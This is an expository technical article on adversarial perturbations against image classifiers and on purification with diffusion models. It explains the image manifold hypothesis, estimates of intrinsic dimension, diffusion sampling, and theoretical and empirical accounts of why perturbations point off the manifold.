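# Removing adversarial perturbations by projecting images back onto the image manifold

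## Background: adversarial perturbations, the image manifold and diffusion models

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that an attacker computes to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. In image classification, the change is often too faint for a person to notice, yet it can make the model switch from a correct label to a wrong one with high confidence. One family of defences, adversarial purification, passes every incoming image through a generative model (a model of what realistic images look like) before it reaches the classifier. The purifier is now often a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. The usual explanation of why this could work is that natural images occupy a thin, low-dimensional region of the space of all pixel arrays, a perturbation moves an image partly out of that region, and the diffusion model moves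 it back towards the region.

### Perturbations, attacks and robust accuracy

A digital image is a list of $n$ numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, and therefore a point in $n$-dimensional space. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small photographs in ten classes, have 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels, so $n = 3{,}072$. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, $n$ is 150,528 at the common size of 224 × 224 pixels. If $x_0$ is the clean image and $\delta$ is the perturbation, the classifier receives $x = x_0 + \delta$.

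Researchers use a norm to limit the size of $\delta$, because otherwise the attacker could simply paste in a picture of a different object. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single colour value. With colour values on a scale from 0 to 1, the customary ℓ∞ limits are 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, or eight and four of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of $\delta$, and an ℓ2 limit confines the perturbed image to a ball around the clean one. Under an ℓ2 limit, an attacker can concentrate most of the change in a handful of pixels, whereas under an ℓ∞ limit a large total change has to be spread over the whole image. A perturbation within 8/255 on CIFAR-10 can have an ℓ2 length of at most $\tfrac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74$. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) ran attacks at this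 limit that produced perturbations with an ℓ2 length of about 1.1.

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture and weights, and can therefore use the gradient of the classifier's error with respect to each pixel to work out how to change the image. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a widely used white-box attack, takes a small step in the direction that increases the error, brings the result back within the permitted limit, and repeats. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. If a purifier processes the image before the classifier does, an attack on the classifier alone is not adaptive, however much the attacker knows about the classifier.

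Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the system still classifies correctly under a stated attack and limit on perturbation size. It is an upper bound on the system's accuracy against the best possible attack within that limit, because a better attack can lower it. A robust accuracy therefore means little without the name of the attack.

### How thin is the set of natural images?

A $d$-dimensional manifold is a set that looks like flat $d$-dimensional space when one zooms in far enough. A curve has $d = 1$, and the surface of a ball has $d = 2$. According to the manifold hypothesis, natural images lie on or near a manifold whose dimension $d$, the intrinsic dimension, is far smaller than $n$. Two observations support this hypothesis. Random pixel values practically never form a picture, so images must be concentrated in a tiny part of the space. Every image also has close neighbours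 that are images, such as those produced by slightly changing its brightness or contrast. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, cite both observations but still call the hypothesis controversial. *Polynomial Denoisers on the Image Manifold* (2026), which bases a network architecture on the hypothesis, describes low dimension as "an empirical and conjectural premise".

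Nobody can write the image manifold down as an equation, so its dimension is a matter of estimation. Pope and colleagues used distances between neighbouring images. On a $d$-dimensional set the number of data points within radius $r$ of a given point grows roughly like $r^d$, so the distances to successive neighbours carry information about $d$. If $r_j$ is the distance from an image to its $j$-th nearest neighbour, and the method looks at $k$ neighbours, the estimate $\hat d$ at that image follows from

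$$\frac{1}{\hat d} = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j<k}\bigl(\ln r_k - \ln r_j\bigr).$$

With $k$ between 3 and 20, Pope and colleagues estimated 13 to 26 dimensions for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet. To check the method, they produced dog pictures using an image generator with only ten free inputs, and the estimate was close to ten.

A true dimension of ten is an easy case, though. In *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022) tried the same estimator on synthetic images with a true dimension of 100, and it gave between 34 and 40. Their own method adds a little noise to one image many times over and records the direction in which a diffusion model would move each noisy copy. These directions point back to the manifold, so they span the space perpendicular to it, and subtracting the dimension of that space from $n$ gives $d$.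 On the synthetic images, this method gave 98 and 100. On MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, it gave 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, while the neighbour-based estimator gave 13 to 14 for the whole set. As a check, they also trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image through a narrow layer and then reconstruct it. The reconstruction error kept falling steeply as that layer was widened past 14, and levelled off only near the diffusion-based estimates.

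Later work supports the suspicion that estimates from neighbour distances are too low. Yeats, Jacobson and colleagues (2025), in *A Connection Between Score Matching and Local Intrinsic Dimension*, found that the same estimator was off by 79 to 85 dimensions on a curved 128-dimensional manifold. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric View of Data Complexity*, used a different diffusion-based method to estimate about 130 dimensions for MNIST and 170 for Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing in the same format).

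| Dataset | Values per image | Neighbour distances (Pope and colleagues) | Diffusion model (Stanczuk and colleagues) | Diffusion model (Kamkari and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 7–13 | 66–152, by digit | about 130 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | – | – | about 170 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 13–26 | – | – |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 26–43 | – | – |

The diffusion-based estimates are also unreliable. Kamkari and colleagues report that theirs depend strongly on the network architecture. With the U-Nets that more complex images require, their automatic procedure stopped producing sensible values, so they ranked CIFAR-10 images by complexity instead. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) ran eight estimators on the same pictures of the digit 1 and got values from about 8 to about 85. Most of the estimates were below 16, but several of the estimators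 rely on neighbour distances and probably share the same bias, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

For a defence, the exact value of $d$ matters less than its ratio to $n$. If estimates from neighbour distances are too low on CIFAR-10 by the same factor as on MNIST's most complex digit, which is between eleven and twelve, the dimension would be around 300, still only a tenth of 3,072. Every correction proposed so far leaves $d$ well below $n$, although "a few dozen dimensions" is probably an underestimate.

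The measured dimension of the image manifold depends on the scale of measurement. Kamkari and colleagues give the example of a doughnut, whose surface is two-dimensional up close but resembles a one-dimensional ring from far away. Similarly, fine variations of an image no longer add to the measured dimension once the noise used to measure it is larger than they are. The manifold may also consist of separate pieces. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) describes evidence from Brown and colleagues that different classes of images lie on separate manifolds with different dimensions. If so, "the image manifold" is shorthand for a collection of manifolds.

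### Tangent and normal directions, projection and reach

A gently curved, two-dimensional sheet of paper ($d = 2$) in a three-dimensional room ($n = 3$) illustrates the geometry. At any point on the sheet, one can move a short distance in two independent directions and stay on the paper. These are the tangent directions. The remaining direction, straight out of the paper, is the normal direction. Images, by contrast, have far more normal directions than tangent ones, with thousands of the former and a few dozen or a few hundred of the latter.

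Any perturbation can be split into two perpendicular components: an on-manifold component, which lies along the tangent directions and turns the image into another plausible image, and an off-manifold component, which lies along the normal directions and moves the image away from natural images. Adversarial perturbations generally have both, and a defence that returns images to the manifold can at best remove only the off-manifold component.

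Projection replaces a point by the nearest point on the manifold. If the manifold is a sheet of paper and the point is a fly hovering just above it, the projection is the spot directly beneath the fly. Permenter and Yuan (2023), in *Interpreting and Improving Diffusion Models from an Optimization Perspective*, write $\mathrm{dist}_{\mathcal K}(x)$ for the distance from $x$ to the manifold $\mathcal K$ and define the projection as the set of points on $\mathcal K$ that attain this distance, since there can be more than one. For example, if the sheet is bent into a U whose two sides are six centimetres apart, a fly midway between them is three centimetres from both. The reach of a manifold is the largest distance within which the nearest point is always unique, so for this sheet it is at most three centimetres. Sharp bends and separate pieces that lie close together both make the reach small.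 If images of cats and images of dogs lie on different pieces, the reach is at most half the gap between them. Theoretical work such as *Provably Learning Diffusion Models under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2026) therefore defines projection only in a tubular neighbourhood, a layer around the manifold thin enough that the nearest point is always unique.

If we start at a point $x_0$ on the manifold and move in a normal direction by less than the reach, projection returns us to exactly $x_0$. Projection cannot undo a move along the manifold, because it leaves points that are already on the manifold where they are. An estimate of the image manifold's dimension does not determine its reach.

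### Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to undo the gradual addition of noise. The forward process takes a clean image $x_0$ and at each timestep shrinks the current image slightly and adds a little Gaussian noise:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_{t-1} + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_t,$$

where $\alpha_t$ is just below 1 and $\epsilon_t$ is a fresh draw of standard Gaussian noise. Nobody needs to run the steps one at a time. After two of them the noise has variance $\alpha_2(1-\alpha_1) + (1-\alpha_2) = 1 - \alpha_1\alpha_2$, and the pattern continues. With $\bar\alpha_t = \alpha_1\alpha_2\cdots\alpha_t$, one formula leads from the clean image to any timestep:

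$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon.$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ is the share of signal variance left at timestep $t$. It starts near 1 and falls towards 0, where only noise remains. The noise level is the ratio of noise to signal,

$$\sigma(t) = \frac{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}.$$

The ratio $\sigma(t)$ is about 0.1 at $\bar\alpha_t = 0.99$ and 1 at $\bar\alpha_t = 0.5$. Dividing $x_t$ by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ gives $y_t = x_0 + \sigma(t)\,\epsilon$, which is the original image at its original brightness plus noise of standard deviation $\sigma(t)$ in every colour value.

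The learned part is a neural network $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)$ that predicts the noise. Training repeats one exercise: draw a clean image, a timestep and some noise, combine them with the formula above, and adjust the network so as to reduce the squared difference between its prediction and the actual noise. Subtracting the predicted noise gives an estimate of the clean image,

$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}.$$

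Because the network is trained with squared error, even a perfect one does not recover $x_0$ exactly. Its prediction $\hat x_0$ is the mean of all the clean images that could have produced $x_t$, weighted by their probability given $x_t$. These images are nearly identical when the noise is low, but at high noise they differ so much that their mean is blurry and need not lie on the image manifold. This is why diffusion models usually denoise in many small steps.

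Theoretical papers often use the score instead of the predicted noise. The score is the gradient of the log-probability density of noisy images, so it points in the direction in which a noisy image becomes more likely fastest. The two differ only by a factor, and Yeats and colleagues write the relation in the rescaled coordinates as $\epsilon_\theta = -\sigma s_\theta$, where $s_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the score. *Convergence of denoising diffusion models under the manifold hypothesis* (De Bortoli, 2022) describes how, if the data lie on a manifold, the score off the manifold grows without bound as the noise vanishes, roughly as one over the noise variance. In practice, samplers avoid this by stopping slightly short of zero noise.

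Two procedures for running the process backwards matter for purification. DDIM (denoising diffusion implicit models) is a deterministic sampler. In the rescaled coordinates, and with $\sigma_t$ short for $\sigma(t)$, Permenter and Yuan write its step as

$$y_{t-1} = y_t - (\sigma_t - \sigma_{t-1})\,\epsilon_\theta,$$

which removes just enough of the predicted noise to get from one noise level to the next. DDPM (denoising diffusion probabilistic models) removes more than that and then puts some fresh noise back. It first goes down to the level $\sigma_{t-1}^2/\sigma_t$ and then adds new random noise until the total is $\sigma_{t-1}$ again. On a step from 0.2 to 0.1, for instance, DDPM goes down to 0.05 and adds fresh noise of standard deviation 0.087. From the same noisy starting point DDIM always arrives at the same image, while DDPM arrives at a different one on each run.

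### The defence as a chain

Purification with a diffusion model joins these parts in a fixed order. The perturbed image $x_0 + \delta$ comes in. The purifier applies the forward formula to it up to some chosen timestep $t^*$, which in rescaled coordinates gives

$$x_0 + \delta + \sigma(t^*)\,\epsilon,$$

with the attacker's perturbation and the defender's additional noise side by side. The diffusion model then denoises from $t^*$ back to zero, on the theory that denoising approximates projection onto the image manifold. Finally the classifier labels the result. If $f$ is the purifier and $g$ the classifier, the output is $g(f(x))$. Liu and Wei trace this combination of forward and reverse process to DiffPure, a method of Nie and colleagues; they also test a variant that skips the additional noise and starts denoising at once. Adversarial training, the main rival approach, trains the classifier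 itself on attacked images, whereas purification can leave the classifier as it is.

Randomness comes from the added noise and, with DDPM, from every reverse step as well. DDIM removes only the second source. Fixing all the random numbers in advance makes $f$ deterministic, so one can measure how the purifier responds to a change in the image alone. A white-box adaptive attacker has to backpropagate through all of $g(f(x))$, including each denoising step, which takes far more computation than attacking $g$ alone. If the random numbers change between runs, the attacker also computes the gradient of a slightly different function from the one that will classify the image.

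## Why part of an adversarial perturbation points off the manifold

A classifier's training images lie on or near the image manifold. If its output changes wrongly along the manifold, some of these images will get the wrong label, and training will correct the error. A steep gradient perpendicular to the manifold does not lower training accuracy, because no training images lie far enough off the manifold to be misclassified as a result. Such a gradient may remain from the random initial weights, or it may develop because it makes the training images easier to separate. Attacks follow the gradient, so their perturbations have an off-manifold component.

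### A linear example

Suppose that natural images with $n = 3{,}072$ values all lie in a flat subspace of $d = 30$ dimensions that passes through the origin. A linear classifier computes the score $f(x) = w \cdot x$ and chooses between two classes by its sign. We can split the weights into $w = w_\parallel + w_\perp$, with $w_\parallel$ in the subspace and $w_\perp$ perpendicular to it. Every natural image has $w_\perp \cdot x = 0$, so $w_\perp$ does not affect the label that the classifier assigns to it.

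Gradient descent does not change $w_\perp$ either. For a training image $x$, the gradient of the loss with respect to $w$ is a scalar multiple of $x$. Each step therefore adds a linear combination of training images to $w$, and this combination lies in the subspace. $w_\perp$ keeps its random initial value unless training uses weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step.

Say that training ends with $\|w_\parallel\| = 1$ and that the initial weights had a standard deviation of 0.05. There are 3,042 perpendicular directions, so

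$$\|w_\perp\| \approx 0.05\sqrt{3042} \approx 2.76, \qquad \|w\| \approx \sqrt{1 + 7.6} \approx 2.93.$$

The shortest ℓ2 perturbation that reaches the decision boundary runs along $w$:

$$\delta = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|^2}\,w, \qquad \|\delta\| = \frac{|f(x)|}{\|w\|}.$$

About 88% of the perturbation's squared length lies off the manifold, since $\|w_\perp\|^2/\|w\|^2 = 7.6/8.6$. An attacker restricted to the subspace would need a perturbation of length $|f(x)|/\|w_\parallel\| = |f(x)|$, which is about 2.9 times the distance to the boundary without that restriction.

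The perturbation has 88% of its squared length off the manifold because there are about a hundred times as many directions off the manifold as along it. The classifier is more sensitive to each direction along the manifold, where the typical weight is $1/\sqrt{30} \approx 0.18$, compared with 0.05 off it. A completely random vector would have an even larger share of its squared length off the manifold, 99%.

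Projection onto the subspace removes the off-manifold component of $\delta$. The remaining component changes the score by only 12% of $f(x)$, so the classifier returns the original label. Random noise of the same length as $\delta$ also has little effect, typically changing the score by $|f(x)|/\sqrt{3072}$, about 1/55 of the change $\delta$ causes. A classifier can therefore be robust to random noise and still be vulnerable to adversarial perturbations.

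Weight decay multiplies all weights by $1 - \eta\lambda$ at each step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the decay strength. Training on the images keeps restoring $w_\parallel$ but not $w_\perp$, so after $T$ steps $w_\perp$ has been multiplied by $(1-\eta\lambda)^T$. Starting from smaller random weights also makes $w_\perp$ smaller. The table assumes that $\|w_\parallel\|$ still ends at 1 and that $\eta\lambda = 0.0001$ where there is decay.

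| Initial standard deviation | Weight decay | $\lVert w_\perp\rVert$ | Off-manifold share of squared length | How many times nearer the boundary is than along the manifold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | none | 2.76 | 88% | 2.9 |
| 0.05 | 10,000 steps | 1.01 | 51% | 1.4 |
| 0.05 | 30,000 steps | 0.14 | 2% | 1.01 |
| 0.005 | none | 0.28 | 7% | 1.04 |

Weight decay at ordinary settings can be far too weak to remove leftover weights perpendicular to the image manifold. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, trained an MNIST classifier with a learning rate of 0.01 and a decay of 0.0001 for 40 epochs (passes through the training set) in batches of 200. Over those 12,000 steps, the decay would shrink these weights by about 1%.

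### Directions with a little variance

Real images fit this description only approximately. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) reports that the best-fitting flat subspace needs 98 dimensions to capture 90% of the variance of CIFAR-10 and 216 for 95%. Images still vary a little in most of the remaining directions.

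*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) analyses what happens when the flat boundary of a two-class linear classifier is tilted towards a direction $z$ along which the images barely vary. If the images do not vary along $z$ at all, tilting the unit weight vector from an angle $\theta_1$ to an angle $\theta_2$ multiplies every image's distance from the boundary by $\cos\theta_2/\cos\theta_1$. Every image stays on the same side of the boundary and keeps its label, but as $\theta_2$ approaches a right angle, the boundary comes arbitrarily close to the images. The result is almost the same if the images vary slightly along $z$. In the paper's example, the variance along $z$ is a millionth of the variance in the other direction, and the tilt goes from 10% to 90% of a right angle. Only 0.2% of the images change label, while the typical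 distance to the boundary falls to about a sixth of its original value.

Tanay, Andrews and Griffin (2018) deliberately built such a classifier in *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations*. They trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, then added more and more weight along the direction in which the training images varied least. The test error stayed at 2.0%, but smaller and smaller perturbations were enough to make the classifier label a 3 as a 7.

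Whether ordinary training tilts the boundary this way depends on regularisation, which means penalties such as weight decay. On the same digits, Tanay and Griffin trained support vector machines, linear classifiers that seek the widest possible gap between the classes. With the strongest regularisation, the weight vector lay about 4 degrees from the line joining the average 3 to the average 7. With the weakest, it lay about 83 degrees away, and most of the extra weight was in low-variance directions, where the classifier was overfitting individual training images. The weight vector never tilted along the completely flat directions, because a support vector machine's weights are a combination of training images and include no leftover initial weights. The perpendicular weights in the linear example and the overfitting in low-variance directions therefore have separate causes, and both can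 occur in a network trained by gradient descent.

Tanay and Griffin's proof covers only linear classifiers. They hypothesise that the same explanation applies to deep networks, because the faint, high-frequency perturbations that fooled their overfitted linear classifiers resemble those that fool deep networks. They also found that penalising the weights does not always prevent this vulnerability. After they rescaled the images so that every direction had equal variance, a regularised classifier reached a test error of 1.5%, but perturbations of about $10^{-18}$ changed its labels. A penalty on the weights protects against small changes in pixels only if the weights act on something close to pixels, and most weights in a deep network do not.

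### Codimension

The codimension of a $d$-dimensional manifold in $n$-dimensional space is $n - d$, the number of normal directions. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, argue that high codimension is a key source of adversarial examples. They assume that each class lies on its own manifold, that these manifolds do not touch, and that an attacker can move any point on them by up to a distance $\varepsilon$. A robust classifier must then be correct throughout a tube of radius $\varepsilon$ around the data. This tube is $n$-dimensional even though the manifolds are only $d$-dimensional.

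Their volume calculation gives an idea of how little of the tube the training images cover. Take a flat, $d$-dimensional piece of manifold and place training images on a regular grid, just densely enough that balls of radius $\varepsilon$ around them cover the whole piece. The balls then fill at most this fraction of the tube:

$$\frac{\pi^{d/2}\,\Gamma\!\left(\frac{n-d}{2}+1\right)}{\Gamma\!\left(\frac{n}{2}+1\right)}\left(\frac{\sqrt d}{2}\right)^{d},$$

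where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For $d = 30$ and $n = 3{,}072$, the bound is below one part in $10^{27}$. A method that guarantees correct labels only near its training images can therefore classify every point of the manifold correctly and guarantee almost nothing about the tube. Even adversarial training has this problem, as it adds perturbed images only within such balls.

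A lack of guarantees does not by itself cause errors, though. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training image, extends its labels outwards in the normal directions. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that it classifies the whole tube correctly if the training images are dense enough and $\varepsilon$ is less than half the gap between the classes. They also trained networks to separate two concentric circles, with 1,000 training points on each, embedded in spaces of increasing dimension. The networks became steadily less robust as the codimension grew. A nearest-neighbour classifier labelled the same adversarial examples almost perfectly, although this was a lenient test because the attack had targeted the networks. On MNIST, an attack designed for the nearest-neighbour classifier did fool it.

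Tanay and Griffin found that adding dimensions does not necessarily make a classifier easier to fool. They enlarged the handwritten digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which multiplied the number of dimensions by more than fifty, and the perturbations needed to fool a linear classifier stayed just as visible. However, they had added slight random noise to every pixel, so the images varied in every direction and the training data constrained the classifier in all of them. Both results fit the linear example, in which the damage depends on the number of normal directions and how much weight training leaves in each.

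### Two-layer ReLU networks

Melamed and colleagues proved that the leftover weights of the linear example also matter in a simple nonlinear network. It has $m$ hidden neurons and computes

$$N(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} u_i \max(w_i \cdot x,\, 0).$$

The function $\max(\cdot,0)$, called a ReLU, leaves positive inputs unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The proof assumes that the data lie exactly in a linear subspace, that the first-layer weights $w_i$ start at random values with variance $1/n$, and that training changes only these weights, by gradient descent without weight decay. It holds for any number and arrangement of training images in the subspace. The gradient of the loss for each $w_i$ is again a combination of training images, so training never changes the part of $w_i$ perpendicular to the subspace.

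If $k$ of the neurons are active at an image (receive a non-negative input), the gradient of the output perpendicular to the subspace has, with high probability, a length of at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{m}\cdot\frac{n-d}{2n}}.$$

With half the neurons active, $n = 3{,}072$ and $d = 30$, this is about 0.5. A large gradient at one point does not guarantee that an adversarial perturbation exists, because moving away from the image switches neurons on and off. A second theorem therefore constructs one by adding the perpendicular weights of the neurons that push the output toward one class and subtracting those of the neurons that push it toward the other. The resulting direction is the same for every image up to sign, and only the required length varies.

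The second theorem is of little use for networks of practical size. It requires $n - d \ge 32(m-1)\log(m^2 n)$, which for these dimensions allows at most eight hidden neurons. Melamed and colleagues regard this as a limitation of their proof technique. The theorem's bound on the length of the perturbation is also loose. If a quarter of the neurons are active and push the output away from the current label, the bound is about 45 times the network's output, whereas an image with values between 0 and 1 has a length of at most 55. The theorem is informative mainly for large $n$, because the length of an image grows like $\sqrt n$, while the output at the images nearest the boundary grows only like a power of $\log n$.

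The same remedies apply here. Weight decay multiplies an upper bound on the perpendicular gradient by the same factor $(1-\eta\lambda)^T$, and smaller initial weights lower the bound in proportion. Melamed and colleagues tried smaller initial weights in a three-layer network, on points from a 28-dimensional sphere in 784 dimensions and on MNIST images reduced to 32 dimensions. Perpendicular and unrestricted attacks then needed larger perturbations, while attacks within the data subspace needed perturbations of about the same size as before.

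The argument that training never changes the weights in directions perpendicular to the manifold fails when the manifold is curved. A direction that is perpendicular to a curved manifold at one image may be tangent to it at another, so training images elsewhere do change the weights in that direction. Any large perpendicular gradient then needs another explanation, and the curved case has been left as an open problem.

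### Clinging and dimpling

The Dimpled Manifold Model of Shamir and colleagues offers an explanation for why part of an adversarial perturbation points off the manifold. They picture the image manifold as a horizontal sheet in a three-dimensional box, with patches of red and blue training points scattered over it. In their simulation, the trained network's decision boundary ran almost parallel to the sheet and very close to it, passing just below the red patches and just above the blue ones. It did not separate the colours with vertical walls through the sheet, as one might expect.

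The model divides training into two phases. The first is the clinging phase, which is typically fast and pulls the boundary towards the sheet. The boundary starts in a random position, and in some region it may lie well above the sheet. All the points there are on the same side of it, so those of one colour are misclassified. Training pulls the boundary down towards those points and does not move it near the others. Where the boundary starts below the sheet, training pulls it up. In the slower dimpling phase, training makes shallow dents in the boundary until each training point is on its correct side.

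Steep gradients perpendicular to the manifold make the second phase easier. If the network's confidence rises sharply with distance from the manifold, a shallow dent in the decision boundary is enough to give a training point a confident label, and the boundary can bend gently between neighbouring points of opposite classes. The same steepness means that every image has an adversarial example a short distance off the manifold. The perturbation looks like noise because a random perpendicular direction spreads this short distance over thousands of pixel values, changing each one only minutely.

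In this simulation the perpendicular gradients develop during training, whereas those of Melamed and colleagues are left over from initialization. The position of the data helps to explain the difference. The simulated sheet lies at height 0.5, so all training points have the same non-zero vertical coordinate, and gradient descent can change the vertical weights. Melamed and colleagues' data lie in a subspace through the origin, so their perpendicular coordinates are zero and gradient descent leaves the corresponding weights unchanged.

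The model assumes that natural images lie near a low-dimensional manifold without much fine structure, and Shamir and colleagues develop it for two classes and ℓ2 distances. They give an intuitive argument for it and support the argument with experiments. They could see the decision boundary directly only in two and three dimensions, using a two-layer network with 4,000 hidden neurons. For CIFAR-10, they tracked the average distance from test images to the decision boundary of a deep network (ResNet50). The distance fell rapidly in the first few epochs and then fluctuated without falling further, as the model predicts. But it was already small before training, and it would also fall if the network became more sensitive to changes in any direction, on or off the manifold. So this experiment alone cannot confirm the model, although their separate measurements also indicate that perturbations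 lie mostly off the manifold.

The argument can be tested more directly on images whose manifold is known exactly. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, generated pictures of curves from a small set of parameters and trained a network to decide whether each curve crosses itself. They used 66 million training images, which should have helped if adversarial examples were due to a shortage of data. The network reached an accuracy of 98.75%, but a PGD attack on the pixels with an ℓ2 limit of 0.15 reduced this to 12.86%. An attack on the parameters, which cannot leave the manifold, never brought accuracy below 94.8%. The two attacks measure distance in different units, so these figures don't compare attacks of equal strength. Training on images with added Gaussian noise, which gives the manifold some thickness, eliminated about 90% of the adversarial errors,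 as one would expect if the errors arose where the original training set had no images. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, also conclude that ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold, and regard those that stay on it as plain generalisation errors.

### Are the perturbations meaningful features?

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) explains the perturbations differently. In Kindermans and Staats's summary, image datasets contain features that predict the label but that people cannot perceive, and classifiers respond to them. Such a feature is non-robust if a tiny perturbation can reverse it. On this account, an adversarial perturbation exploits a feature the classifier was right to learn, and the gradient is steep because that feature helps predict the label.

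Their main evidence is a relabelling experiment, which Shamir and colleagues explain using two classes, cats and guacamole. A first network learns to tell them apart. An attack then perturbs each training image until the first network assigns it to the other class. A second network trains only on the perturbed images, with the new labels, so every image labelled guacamole looks like a cat to a person. The second network still labels a significant fraction of ordinary images correctly, so the perturbations must carry information that also applies to natural images.

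The linear example cannot reproduce this result, so leftover weights alone cannot fully explain it. If the perturbations are purely off-manifold, then within the subspace the second classifier's training set consists of ordinary images with their labels swapped. The perturbations predict the new labels perfectly, but only through directions in which ordinary images have no component. On ordinary images, the second classifier would therefore do no better than guessing, and would probably get the labels backwards.

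Shamir and colleagues reply that a curved boundary makes the result unsurprising. Suppose the first network's boundary runs a distance $\varepsilon$ below the cat images and $\varepsilon$ above the guacamole images, and the network labels everything above it "cat". The attack moves the cats down by $2\varepsilon$ and the guacamoles up by $2\varepsilon$. The second network's boundary follows the warped sheet of moved images, then dimples back by $\varepsilon$ to fit the new labels. It ends up $\varepsilon$ below the cats' original positions and $\varepsilon$ above the guacamoles', almost exactly where the first network's boundary was, so ordinary cats and guacamoles fall on the correct sides. The explanation is coherent, but it depends on the second boundary following the warped sheet smoothly enough to be in the right place at test images as well.

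Shamir and colleagues call the two accounts complementary. They associate non-robust features with off-manifold directions, and the robust features that people recognise with on-manifold ones. However, they describe non-robust features as "non-indicative", whereas Ilyas and colleagues require them to be predictive. The two accounts are therefore incompatible for directions in which natural images do not vary at all, because such directions cannot predict anything about the images.

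Natural images vary only slightly in some directions. For example, a faint texture might differ between images of cats and images of guacamole by less than a person can see. A classifier that puts a large weight on this texture gains some accuracy but becomes vulnerable to small changes, as with Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary. Whether the texture counts as on-manifold depends on the scale at which one measures the manifold. If natural images do not vary at all in the direction of a perturbation, projection can remove it without losing any information about the image. But a purifier that preserves faint, predictive textures may also preserve a perturbation that imitates them, and one that smooths them away also removes information that the classifier was using.

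## How much of a perturbation is off the manifold

Splitting a perturbation into on-manifold and off-manifold components requires the tangent directions of the image manifold at the attacked image. Nobody knows these directions for natural images, so every measurement relies on a stand-in for the manifold. Some researchers train an autoencoder or another generative model and treat the images it can produce as the manifold. Others fit a flat subspace to real images, or generate synthetic images from a few parameters so that they know the manifold exactly. A stand-in with too many dimensions tends to overstate the on-manifold component, and one with too few understates it.

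### The share of a random direction

Call the squared length of the on-manifold component, divided by the squared length of the whole perturbation, the tangent share. For a perturbation in a completely random direction, the expected tangent share is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\|\delta_\parallel\|^2}{\|\delta\|^2}\right] = \frac{d}{n}.$$

This follows from symmetry. We can rotate the axes so that the first $d$ of them are the tangent directions. A random unit vector has the same expected squared coordinate, $1/n$, along every axis, so the expected squares of its $d$ tangent coordinates add up to $d/n$.

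On CIFAR-10, where $n = 3{,}072$, the baseline is about 1% if the manifold has 30 dimensions and about 10% if it has 300, so random noise is at least 90% off-manifold. An attack's perturbation being 95% off-manifold therefore doesn't by itself show that the classifier is especially sensitive to leaving the manifold. That depends on how the tangent share compares with $d/n$. A share below this baseline means that the attack favours normal directions, while a share above it means that the classifier responds more strongly to a typical tangent direction than to a typical normal one, even if most of the perturbation's length is off the manifold. In the linear example, the tangent share was 12%, above the baseline of 1%.

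### Splitting perturbations with an autoencoder

Shamir and colleagues measured the tangent share on three datasets. For each test image, they used an autoencoder to compress it to $k$ numbers, changed each number slightly in turn, and decoded the results. The $k$ resulting changes in the image span a tangent space. They then ran an ℓ2 PGD attack that stopped as soon as the classifier's label changed, and projected the perturbation onto that space. The CIFAR-10 autoencoder covered only planes and cars, and the ImageNet one only goldfish and white sharks.

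They report the average ratio of the perturbation's length to the length of its on-manifold component: 3.68 for MNIST, 5.59 for CIFAR-10 and 5.5 for ImageNet. The tangent shares in the table are the inverse squares of these ratios. The true average shares may be somewhat higher, because the ratios were averaged before they were inverted. The table also shows how much the on-manifold component contributes to the attack's effect, measured as the change in the gap between the classifier's scores for the new and original classes. The last column compares an attack confined to the tangent space with an unrestricted one.

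| Dataset | $k$ | Random baseline $k/n$ | Tangent share of the attack | Contribution to the effect | Distance needed on the manifold, relative to an unrestricted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 2.0% | 7.4% | 8% | 3.6 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 4.2% | 3.2% | 4% | 6.2 times |
| ImageNet | 3,584 | 2.4% | 3.3% | 2% | 5.7 times |

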